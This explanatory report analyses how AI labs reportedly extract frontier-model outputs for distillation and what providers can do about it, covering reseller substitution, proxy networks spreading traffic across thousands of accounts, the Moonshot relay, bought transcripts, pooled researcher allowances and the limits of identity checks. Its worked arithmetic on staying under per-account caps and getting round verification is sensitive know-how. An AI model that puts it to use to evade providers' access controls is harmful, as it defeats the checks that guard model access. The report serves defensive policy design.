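Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany began with research papers from two 2024 conferences and searched the accompanying code for requests sent to unofficial services. They followed the addresses in those requests through other public code and found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study came out.

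They tested three of the 17 services, although Qian's article says they audited all 17. They chose these three for their popularity, accessibility and wide range of models. At each service they tested the same eight models, which gave 24 combinations. Their main method was to send a fixed set of questions to each combination and compare the replies with those of 60 known models.

In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies best matched a different model from the one the service claimed to sell. Another three matched the right model but differed from it by an unusually large amount. Five of the eight cases at one service were mismatches, as were four at another and two at the third. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model from Zhipu, and one of the two charged the full official price for it.

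Chance errors would not produce so many mismatches. When the researchers tested the method on systems whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of those running the advertised model and missed 5 percent of the substitutes. In four of the 11 cases, though, the match was to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a mismatch does not always mean that the customer got something cheaper.

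Customers can also get poor answers from the right model. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. The resellers' replies all matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Qian cites the drop as evidence that a different model was swapped in. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

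Substitution helps the provider, because a lab that pays a reseller for a million Claude exchanges may get fewer genuine ones. But a provider cannot rely on this, because the audit did not cover Claude and a large buyer can test what it receives. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese labs already use elaborate quality checks to detect providers' countermeasures, and the same checks might expose a dishonest reseller.

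### Heavy accounts and light accounts

Mo Li resells access by dividing an account among several people, and at the busiest times dozens of people used one account in a day. If 40 people make 25 exchanges each, the account's total is 1,000, ten times the example cap of 100, even though each person is well under the cap. The provider has not caught a distiller, though it may still ban the account for breaking its rules on resale.

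A distiller may use accounts that each look ordinary. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Suppose ordinary customers make 20 exchanges a day through each account. A lab that spreads another 100,000 a day evenly across 20,000 accounts adds only five to each, for a total of 25. If each account were capped at 100 a day, the lab could make 1.6 million exchanges a day before any account reached its limit.

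Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the number of exchanges that principal *i* obtains through account *j*. The provider sees each account's total, which is the sum of *x*ᵢⱼ over all principals, but wants to limit each principal's total, which is the sum over all accounts. The two totals are the same when each account serves one principal and each principal uses one account. Once resellers mix the traffic, the provider can infer almost nothing about the principals' totals from the accounts' totals. Two accounts with 100 exchanges each could be serving 200 people who asked one question each, or a single lab that took all 200 exchanges. The provider can be sure only that no principal took more than the accounts' combined total.

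A single account can also mix requests from different labs. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed all of those accounts' requests to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's total and understated the totals for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Overall traffic and payment patterns do not distinguish labs from other customers. Team Cymru found 17 servers that sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The imbalance might come from automated distillation, but coding tools also send long files and get short replies, and the researchers could not read the traffic. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that cryptocurrency payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rise in the days after American companies release new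 models. Labs could be contributing to that rise, since MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but ordinary developers also like to try new models. The payment data are also incomplete, because only 40 of the 100 resellers that Chainalysis surveyed took cryptocurrency.

### The Moonshot relay

A lab can also act as the reseller. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude instead of answering them with its own Kimi models. The customers saw Claude's answers and believed they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from them for training.

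Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts belonging to a proxy network. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Each account handled about 56 requests on average, or slightly under six a day. Most of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable model lines.

A cap of 100 requests a day would have required only 300 accounts, so the cap cannot explain why there were so many. Perhaps the network rotated through them quickly. If each account lasted a single day, about 538 were active at a time and each made 56 requests. The network may also have used the same accounts for other customers, in which case six requests a day per account was only Moonshot's share. Or it may have kept use low to make the accounts look ordinary.

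The relay also supplied Moonshot with realistic prompts, because Moonshot's customers sent whatever they were working on. One was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. Such varied requests make a relay harder to detect, whereas the February campaigns stood out partly because they repeated similar prompts thousands of times. The exchanges were also cheap. If each cost a cent at the official price, 300,000 would cost $3,000, or $300 at a tenth of that price, and Moonshot was charging customers for the answers. Long coding requests would cost more.

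At the rate Anthropic measured, the relay accounts for only part of what Moonshot collected. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July. At 30,000 a day, the relay would have produced about 2.8 million of them, or 12 percent. Either the relay grew well beyond its level in those ten days, or Moonshot gathered most of its exchanges in other ways. DeepSeek also ran a relay, which selected users who reached its models through certain coding tools. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July but did not say how many came from the relay.

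Counting queries by end customer can miss a relay that keeps copies of the answers. Suppose Moonshot had truthfully labelled every request with a code for the person who wrote it. Anthropic would have seen many people, most of them probably asking a modest number of questions. A cap on each person would have let nearly all the traffic through, while Moonshot kept copies of everything. The provider therefore has to count an intermediary that keeps the answers as a principal in its own right.

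### Buying answers that already exist

A lab can obtain a model's outputs without sending queries itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. Those people had used Claude through outside applications or routing services, which logged their conversations and sold them. SenseTime also had Claude write software for its distillation system and start and monitor training runs. A cap on SenseTime's own accounts could have restricted that engineering work, but it would not have stopped SenseTime from buying the transcripts.

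Suppose a reseller has 5,000 customers who each make 40 exchanges a day. None of them reaches a cap of 100 a day, and after 30 days the reseller has six million exchanges to sell. A lab can buy the whole log without sending any queries itself. If the reseller then sells the same log to four more labs, the five labs hold 30 million exchanges between them, although the provider served only six million. Anyone who estimates extraction from the provider's own traffic would miss this multiplication, though no single lab can get more from the log than the provider served.

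A lab that buys transcripts cannot choose the prompts, and the reseller may have answered some of them with a cheaper model. Claude also now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered full reasoning from saved exchanges, but only by making further requests to Claude. A buyer who tried the same would again be sending queries that a cap could count.

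MiniMax became a reseller itself, through the shell company mentioned earlier. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to collect its paying customers' exchanges for training. The choice of models is weak evidence on its own, because a reseller might see more demand for models that its customers cannot buy directly, but the hidden ownership is harder to explain innocently.

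### What to require of authorised resellers

Providers' general customer terms already prohibit much of this. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to resell or redistribute API keys. Anthropic does not allow use from China, and Qian reports that since September 2025 it has also excluded any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Markovic quotes a Team Cymru engineer who says that the major providers prohibit customers from training competing models on their outputs.

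These rules give a provider grounds to ban an account, but they leave gaps. The ownership rule works only if the provider can identify the owner, which MiniMax's shell company was apparently designed to prevent. A lab that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to the provider's terms. A prohibition on reselling keys also does not specify how an authorised reseller should count its customers' use or whether it may keep their exchanges, so a provider has to cover those points in its contracts with aggregators and cloud platforms.

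Checking a reseller's credentials is not enough, because the supplier would learn who the reseller is but not who uses the service or how much. An operator called Tang Ke told 中国新闻周刊 that his supplier had begun to require a Chinese internet licence from anyone who wanted to resell access. As he understands it, applicants for the licence need a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital.

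A provider could instead require resellers to attach an identifier for the end customer to every request. The identifier could be a random code rather than a name. This would let the provider add up a customer's use at one reseller, but a customer who bought from three resellers would have three codes and three allowances. To prevent this, all resellers could derive the code in the same way, by scrambling a company registration or identity document number with a secret key, so that each customer had the same code everywhere. If the provider held the key, it could scramble a particular company's number and check whether the result matched a code, so some customers might prefer an independent body to hold the key.

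The codes would have to cover every route to the model. Anthropic says that proxy networks spread their accounts across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. If the API and three cloud platforms each allow 100 exchanges a day, a customer who uses all four can make 400. Where access is resold several times, each reseller would also have to pass the codes on. One of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested drew on more than 54 suppliers and listed some of them as having undisclosed origins. A provider could count all of a reseller's requests without codes as one customer's, which would give the reseller a reason to get codes from those further down the chain.

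With the codes in place, the provider can apply the same cap to each of a reseller's customers as to each of its own (a pass-through limit). The provider should also limit the reseller's total, because a reseller that secretly keeps its customers' exchanges can learn from all of them. That limit could rise with the number of customers the provider has confirmed, and an honest reseller with a growing business could easily justify a request for more.

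The obvious way for a reseller to cheat is to invent customers. It earns more when it sells more, so it may be tempted to report one large buyer as ten small ones. Douceur described this problem with vouching. The provider therefore needs a right to audit, and how it picks customers to check matters a great deal. Suppose 50 of a reseller's 1,000 customers are fictitious. An auditor who checks 50 at random has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. If only five are fictitious, the chance falls to about 23 percent.

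Choosing by volume works better. Suppose the five false customers each use their full 100 exchanges a day, while the real ones average 20. The false customers then account for about 2.5 percent of exchanges, so an auditor who picks 50 at random and checks who made them has a 71 percent chance of reaching at least one false customer. The reseller could lower the odds by using each false identity less, but then it would need more of them. Even a careful audit may pass a shell company that has real papers, a bank account and somebody to answer the phone.

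Audits also create a conflict over records, because the auditor needs to know which customer made each request, but a reseller that stores full conversations for the auditor is building the kind of log that labs want to buy. The contract could require the reseller to keep only a customer ID, the time and the number of tokens, and to delete the text after delivering the answer. The provider can look up the text in its own records if it has kept them. Deletion is hard to verify, since the reseller can copy a log without leaving a trace at the provider. A partial check would be to buy access as an ordinary customer, send distinctive prompts and look for those exchanges in datasets that vendors offer for sale.

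## Estimating what vetted researchers can collect together

Even if a provider vets every researcher carefully, a group can together collect more outputs than the provider meant any one party to have. If a programme allows each approved researcher 2,000 outputs a month, twelve colleagues who use their full allowances for six months will have 144,000 outputs, almost as many as the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026.

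Whether the twelve have broken their access agreement depends on how the outputs came together and what anyone does with them afterwards.

### Four forms of pooling

Colleagues on one project routinely share outputs, and providers plan for it. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, lets a team hold a single award (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers an approved researcher three free seats, two of them for collaborators, who may work at another university. The standard contracts also allow sharing, because the customer owns the outputs under both Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. Using the outputs to train a competing model would breach either contract.

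Separate projects also exchange data. For example, one lab might trade Claude's solutions to chemistry problems for another lab's Claude translations. Since both labs own their outputs, they can generally swap them. But Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. A lab that shares its data knowing that the recipient plans to train such a model is in breach, even if it trains nothing itself. It is less clear whether a lab that never asked about the recipient's plans would also be in breach. An agreement could avoid the question by allowing outputs to be used only for the approved project. ACCESS, a US scheme that allocates computing time, offers a partial precedent. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) lets members use the computers only for the work they described in their applications, but expects them to publish what they find.

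The same researchers can build up a collection over several projects by keeping the outputs from each one. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers can get up to $1,000 of credit for 12 months, and anyone who needs more can apply again and report progress. At the assumed price of a cent per exchange, five full awards would pay for 500,000 exchanges. Repeat applications would look normal, since many scientists move from one related grant to the next. Researchers may also qualify for several programmes at once. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to AI, covers ten programmes, including four run by Anthropic and two by OpenAI.

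In the remaining form of pooling, independent groups publish their data without intending to pool it, and a third party combines it. Twenty papers that each release 10,000 exchanges would supply 200,000 to anyone who downloads them all. Publishing data is normal scientific practice, and a company that downloads the files may never have accepted the provider's terms. SenseTime was in a similar position when it bought transcripts from data vendors, except that published data would be free.

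### Rules on access and rules on outputs

Research schemes have detailed rules about who may log in. The *Good Neighbor Use Policy* of UNM CARC, a computing centre at the University of New Mexico, forbids users to share accounts even with their faculty supervisors, because sharing defeats the account limits that the centre uses to divide its machines fairly. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) allows each lab one discounted plan of up to 25 seats. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), written for safety researchers testing models before release, forbid them to share their access rights with anyone.

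Few of these schemes restrict what researchers do with the outputs as tightly.

| Rules | Sharing access | Sharing or reusing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial terms | The customer answers for all activity under its account | The customer owns outputs but may not train competing models or help others to do so |
| OpenAI's services agreement, May 2025 | One user per account; no shared logins or transferred keys | The customer owns outputs but generally may not train competing models |
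| OpenAI's early access terms, 2024 | No sharing of access rights | No distillation and no training of any model |
| Anthropic's plan for scientists | One plan per lab; opening more accounts to get extra discounted seats counts as abuse | Same as the commercial terms |
| ACCESS | One ID per person; no shared logins | Research should be intended for publication |
| UNM CARC | No shared accounts | Publications should credit the centre |

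Twelve researchers who each use their own login and then copy their files into one folder comply with everything in the middle column. The closest thing to a rule against pooling is a clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement that forbids customers from circumventing usage limits. It might cover people who join a programme only to enlarge a colleague's dataset, but applying it to colleagues who did their own work and compared results later would stretch its meaning.

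The rules on training are also hard for a research group to apply. In *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic permits customers to train specialised tools, such as programs that summarise text or sort it by sentiment. It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots, but also "using Outputs as training targets for models", and a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels does that. Even if the rules do allow such tools, a group could assemble 100,000 summaries within the rules to train a summariser, and a student could later use the same file to train a chatbot. The blanket ban in OpenAI's early access terms is easier to follow, though it rules out some harmless research.

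### What the 144,000 outputs are worth

A group can collect at most the sum of its members' allowances, but it may learn much less from those answers if members ask the same questions. Researchers in one field often test models on the same standard question sets. If all twelve researchers ask the same 12,000 questions, they will have 144,000 answers to only 12,000 questions. The extra answers have some value, because a model's answers vary and the group can keep the best one, but they add much less than answers to new questions would.

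Suppose that *n* researchers each collect *m* outputs, and that a fraction *f* of each person's prompts comes from a set that everybody uses. If the rest do not overlap, the number of distinct prompts is

*D* = *m* × [*f* + *n*(1 − *f*)]

In the example, *n* is 12 and *m* is 12,000.

| Share of prompts in common | Distinct prompts | Share of the 144,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,000 | 8% |
| 80% | 38,400 | 27% |
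| Half | 78,000 | 54% |
| None | 144,000 | 100% |

A group can reach the bottom row by dividing the topics in advance, with one member taking algebra, another debugging and another contract law. This also avoids some of the diminishing returns within each topic. Khilar's small model gained only about twice as much from 10,000 mathematics exchanges as from 1,000. If other skills follow a similar curve, a group will gain less from each additional allowance it uses on the same topic. If twelve people each take a different topic, they will have 12,000 exchanges on each one, and the student model will learn twelve skills instead of getting slightly better at one.

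Researchers do not always need to coordinate to avoid overlap. If each of the twelve independently chose 12,000 prompts at random from a million possible ones, together they would still cover about 135,000 different prompts. If there were only 20,000 to choose from, they would cover practically all of them. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a group has coordinated, since it may only reflect a large number of possible prompts.

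The kind of answer collected also matters. A researcher who studies when a model refuses dangerous requests may collect thousands of refusals, and one who runs multiple-choice tests may collect thousands of single letters. DeepSeek asked for written-out reasoning and for grades it could use in training. To estimate what honest groups typically collect, a provider should count distinct prompts with long answers, separately for each skill. For setting a limit, the raw sum is safer, because a group that wants to train a model will choose its prompts so that as many answers as possible are useful for training.

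### What holds researchers back

An approved researcher has more to lose than someone who bought an account for a dollar. The provider knows the researcher's name and employer, so a banned researcher cannot easily come back as somebody else. Friedman and Resnick wanted an identifier that each person could obtain only once, and a scientist's professional name comes close. ACCESS holds the lead researcher of each project responsible for vetting its members and making sure they follow the rules. A user who breaks them can lose access to both the central service and the computers at participating sites.

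Institutions also have something to lose if their researchers break a provider's rules. Anyone who applies to Anthropic's AI for Science programme must have the consent of their employer or university, and Anthropic puts the credits in the organisation's account. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* bind the university's users to OpenAI's policies. If the university is the customer, one research group's breach could in principle lead the provider to suspend everybody, which gives administrators a reason to watch heavy users. The threat may be milder in practice, because the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement lets the company start by asking the customer to suspend the individual who broke the rules.

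Losing future access is a serious threat to a researcher whose work depends on one model. It matters less to someone who can do the same work with another company's model, or who is about to leave academia. The threat deters only people who know they are breaking a rule and expect someone to notice.

Reviewing outputs is one way to detect misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to examine early-access users' prompts and answers to enforce its terms. A reviewer might catch someone who has approval to study refusals but asks for thousands of worked proofs. Pooling is harder to catch because the reviewer sees the requests but not the shared folder where researchers combine their outputs. In an enclave, a reviewer checks everything before it leaves, but twelve batches of 2,000 outputs could each look reasonable. To detect pooling, the reviewer would have to compare each batch with what the person's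 colleagues have already taken out.

### Where those checks weaken

A provider often vets only the head of a lab. Under Anthropic's plan for scientists, a verified lab head can add students and other researchers, up to 25 seats in total. If each seat allowed the example's 2,000 outputs a month, the lab could collect 50,000 a month and match DeepSeek's total in three months. Students and visitors also leave, sometimes for AI companies. ACCESS requires lead researchers to remove members who no longer have permission to use the project's allocation, but they can't delete files from a former member's laptop.

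Shared logins make the count of people unreliable. UNM CARC offers users help with "the problems that often lead people to want to share accounts", so its staff have evidently seen account sharing before. Strict eligibility rules can make sharing more tempting. San José State University's *ChatGPT Usage Eligibility* excludes students on leave, former students and contractors. Any of them might still be helping to finish a paper, and borrowing a colleague's password would be the easiest solution. NLR, a US national laboratory, makes this harder by requiring a physical or virtual token as well as a password, and it disables the token when the user's entitlement ends.

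A researcher who changes universities can get a second allowance, because OpenAI does not transfer Researcher Access credits and requires a new application. Suppose a researcher spends $800 of a $1,000 award, moves, and receives another $1,000. At a cent per exchange, she can collect 180,000 exchanges in total, though neither award exceeds the limit. ACCESS avoids part of this problem by allowing each person only one ID and merging or cancelling duplicates. An AI company could likewise keep a running total for each person across institutions and awards.

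Publication is the hardest of these to deal with, because other scientists often need the raw outputs to check a result. A provider could let researchers publish their scores and a sample of the outputs, and let reviewers inspect the rest on request. That would slow down anyone assembling a training set, but it would also make errors harder to find. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) recommends a standard research addendum to AI companies' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets. The addendum would permit research that the terms currently block, with ethical oversight. It could also specify how many raw outputs a project may release.

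Limiting the total collected and spotting pooling both become harder as programmes grow. With 200 members, a per-person cap keeps the programme's total fairly small. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a programme for 100,000 people, although OpenAI planned to start with 10,000. University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was reviewing more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats. If 100,000 people could each collect 2,000 outputs a month, the total would be 200 million a month, more than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months. Twelve people pooling their data would be almost impossible to pick out in a programme that large.

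### Impostors and genuine researchers

In February, Anthropic reported fraudulent educational, security-research and start-up accounts. This is evidence that distillers abuse the academic route, but not that approved researchers pool their outputs. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to "specific researchers", but they worked for DeepSeek. Anthropic did not say how many of the fraudulent accounts came through each route, so the share that involved universities is unknown.

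Anthropic responded by tightening verification on all three routes. That should help against impostors, but the twelve researchers in the example would pass any identity check, and limiting them would take something like a single query allowance for the whole group. A professor who lends an approved account to a company falls between these two cases, because the identity is real but the account is used on the company's behalf. The professor has broken the rules on access and on competing models.

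There appears to be no publicly documented case of approved researchers pooling their outputs to distil a closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, since copying files into a shared folder leaves no trace at the provider, and researchers who did it in good faith would have no reason to report it. The risk is inferred from the size of the allowances and the gaps in the rules.

Current programmes for publicly available models may also be too generous for pooling to matter much. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits for one AI for Science project. At one cent per exchange, that would buy five million exchanges, more than 30 times DeepSeek's total. At five cents, for longer answers, it would buy one million. A single dishonest project could therefore collect enough to do harm without partners. Pooling makes a larger difference where the provider deliberately keeps each person's allowance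 small, as it might for an unreleased model.

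## Choosing identity checks and knowing what each proves

A per-identity cap depends on uniqueness, meaning that nobody holds two accounts, but most identity checks establish something else. A code sent by email shows that the provider can reach the customer, a passport shows a legal identity, and a company register shows that a firm exists. A distiller who wants 50 accounts can often pass such checks for each one.

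| Check | What it establishes | What it asks of an honest customer | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email code | The customer can read one mailbox | A few seconds | Who the customer is and how many mailboxes they have |
| Text-message code | The customer can receive a text at one number | A phone number and about a minute | Who controls the number and how many others they control |
| Payment card | A card issuer will accept the charge | A card and a billing address | Whether the card is the customer's own |
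| Government ID and live selfie | A person who resembles the photo was present | A valid document, a phone camera and a face scan | Whether that person has other accounts, and who uses this one afterwards |
| Company registration | A legal entity exists and somebody can act for it | Official papers and a registration number | Who owns the entity |
| Ownership check | Who holds the shares | Disclosure of owners, possibly in several countries | Who has control without holding shares |
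| Institutional vetting | An organisation answers for the user and the purpose | An application and a review | What members do with the answers |
| Proof of unique personhood | The person has no other account | Enrolment with an issuer, perhaps with an eye scan | The person's purpose, and who receives the answers |

The table orders the checks only roughly from weak to strong, because the checks prove different things. For example, a provider may know that a customer is unique but nothing else about them, or it may know a university well without knowing how many accounts its staff hold.

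### What providers ask for

According to Qian, opening an Anthropic account requires a phone number, a card issued outside China and a matching billing address. The card is better evidence of identity than the phone number, because a bank has normally identified the cardholder. But one bank customer may have many virtual card numbers, and a stolen card comes with a real address that belongs to somebody else.

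Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID in April 2026, and Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to do so. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for the physical document and sometimes a live selfie, and rules out photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. An outside company, Persona, runs the check.

Few customers have to go through the identity check. Anthropic says it can require identification when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that don't provide it. A spokesman said in June that the requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). These users can avoid a suspension by passing the check.

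OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checks that customers may have to pass before they can use certain models or programmes. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with government registers. An individual shows a physical ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, but OpenAI does not explain how it would recognise someone who came back with a different document. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have. Singh reported in Business Standard that an earlier version let one ID verify an organisation every 90 days. Somebody whose organisation had lost access might therefore have been able to verify another within three months.

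Company documents may reveal little about ownership. Anthropic excludes entities more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, but according to its help page, it asks an organisation only for its legal name, address and registration number, plus an ID for the person applying. A reviewer could use these details to find the company in a public register, but many registers do not list the ultimate owners.

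The provider also has to decide how to count indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of the applicant. Multiplying the shares gives 36 percent, which is under the limit, even though the Chinese company controls both firms. A distiller could arrange its companies to suit whichever method the provider uses. MiniMax's shell company avoided the ownership calculation by not disclosing its parent.

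Institutional vetting goes further, because the provider also asks what the customer plans to do. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. It has two tiers, Blue and Red, and OpenAI requires individual members to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the ID check, which connects a real person to the account, from the key, which protects the account at later logins. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key, so a member cannot give ten buyers access by selling them a password. The member could still send the key to one buyer, or log in and forward other people's requests.

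OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security work and the workspace they intend to use, which should carry no traffic from their own customers. It forbids them to resell or proxy the access. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requests must also come from IP addresses that OpenAI has approved.

Anthropic has argued for similar programmes in biology. The same research on a new compound may lead to a medicine or a poison, and software that screens requests cannot reliably detect which the user wants. Anthropic concludes that it must also check the user's account and institution. Distillation presents the same difficulty because a student and a distiller may ask for the same worked solution.

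### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no US federal law appears to require a company that sells a model's answers to verify its customers. The closest rule in force covers chip exports. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide substantial computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

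The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. It applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot get around it by splitting work among connected sites. To stay below the limit, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chips. It probably does not cover a company that only sells answers from a model, though this is uncertain. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau has held since 2009 that providing computing power through the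 cloud is not an export. The Bureau took a similar view of software that foreigners use on an American server but cannot download, which describes a closed model fairly well. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

An earlier proposal was much closer to a general duty to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, resellers would have had the same duty, and both would have had to look into customers' foreign beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control those customers. The Bureau does not appear to have finalized the proposal. It covered rented machines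 such as virtual servers, but did not clearly cover models that customers can only query.

Two bills introduced in 2026 rely on voluntary action:

- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST, the US standards institute, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it covers organisations operating under the direction of a company from one of those countries, as well as those with headquarters there. That definition could reach a front company whose shares belong to somebody else.
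- The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The government has also delayed a corporate ownership rule that would extend export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until January 10, 2027. For now, an AI company that wants to exclude customers by ownership has to do so through its own terms.

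### What verification adds to the price

As worked out above, accounts add *c*/(*qL*) to the price of each exchange, where *c* is the cost of an account, *q* is the daily cap and *L* is the account's lifetime in days. Suppose *q* is 100 and an identity check raises *c* from $1 to $30. The table shows the added price per exchange and the total for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

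| Cost of an account | Banned after 10 days | Banned after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.001; $151,000 | $0.005; $755,000 |
| $30 | $0.03; $4.5 million | $0.15; $22.7 million |

At 100 exchanges a day and an assumed price of one cent per exchange for using the model, buying a $30 account that lasts ten days makes each exchange four times as expensive. If the account lasts two days, each exchange costs 16 times as much. Honest customers barely notice the added expense, because even if they value the trouble of verifying at $30, it adds less than a tenth of a cent to each exchange over a year.

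Alibaba could afford even the highest of these totals, so money alone may not stop a large company. Recruiting enough people would be harder than paying for them, because the company would need 151,000 verified accounts in one case and 755,000 in the other.

The table assumes that every customer verifies at sign-up. If the provider asks for proof only from flagged accounts, the distiller can abandon those accounts instead of verifying them. Suppose the provider flags a one-dollar account after two days. Getting it through the check would cost another $29 and allow eight more days of use, yielding 800 exchanges at 3.6 cents each. A new account would cost a dollar and yield 200 exchanges at half a cent each, so the distiller would abandon the flagged one. A selective check therefore works mainly by shortening account lifetimes, and does little to raise *c*.

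A provider might instead require ID only from customers who want a large allowance, which would spare light users the check. The distiller would then compare what each kind of account adds to the cost of an exchange. If an unverified account allows 20 exchanges a day and lasts ten days, it adds half a cent per exchange, while a verified account with the same lifetime adds three cents. To equalize these costs, the provider would have to cut the unverified allowance to about three exchanges a day. Customers might tolerate that limit in a free trial, but hardly in a paid service.

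### Making a ban last

A document check alone does not prove that an applicant is new to the provider. One person may hold a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accept all three. If a provider compares only document numbers, that person can open three accounts, or return twice after a ban. A replacement passport may allow another account, since it usually has a new number.

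Comparing names and dates of birth would catch most people who register more than once, but it would also mistake different people who share both for the same person. The provider could compare faces instead. An ordinary selfie check only compares the face in front of the camera with the photo on the document. To check that someone hasn't already registered, the provider has to compare the new face with every face it has already accepted.

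Each additional stored face that a newcomer is compared with adds another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a newcomer compared with ten million stored faces will match ten strangers on average. Even at one error in a billion, about 1 percent of newcomers would be wrongly matched. A provider that only wants to keep banned users from returning could compare newcomers with just the faces behind banned accounts. With 25,000 of those faces, it would wrongly stop about 2.5 percent of newcomers at one error in a million, and almost none at one in a billion.

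When a uniqueness check works, someone who has sold one account to a distiller cannot sell another after the provider bans it. This is the advantage of the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day and an account lifetime of ten days, each recruit yields at most 1,000 exchanges. If the provider checks only documents, the same recruit can open another account with a different document, so the distiller needs fewer recruits.

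### People hired to pass the checks

Qian describes agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to complete verification in person. She relies on informal conversations and desk research, which are weak evidence of how common this is. She also says AI tools can produce fake IDs and digital doubles realistic enough to pass remote checks.

For a price, she points to Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to give each person one digital identity. Merchants in Cambodia and Kenya harvested iris scans that sold for under $30. This suggests that a strong biometric check may add only tens of dollars to *c*. It doesn't give the price of a verified Claude account, since Worldcoin ran a different check for a different purpose, and an agent who flies abroad to find recruits has other expenses. An iris scan can show that nobody has enrolled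 that eye before, but not who will use the credential afterwards.

The timing of the distillation campaigns also suggests that selective checks have had limited effect. Anthropic introduced its ID checks in April 2026, before most of the exchanges it attributed to Alibaba and DeepSeek. The campaigns might have been larger without the checks, and Anthropic has not published how many accounts the checks removed. Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China without verifying her identity.

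Better evidence that checks raise prices comes from the trade in phone numbers. The Cambridge researchers attributed the high prices in Japan and Australia partly to photo identification rules. Those rules apply to everyone who buys a SIM card, so they raise *c* in a way that a check on a few flagged accounts does not.

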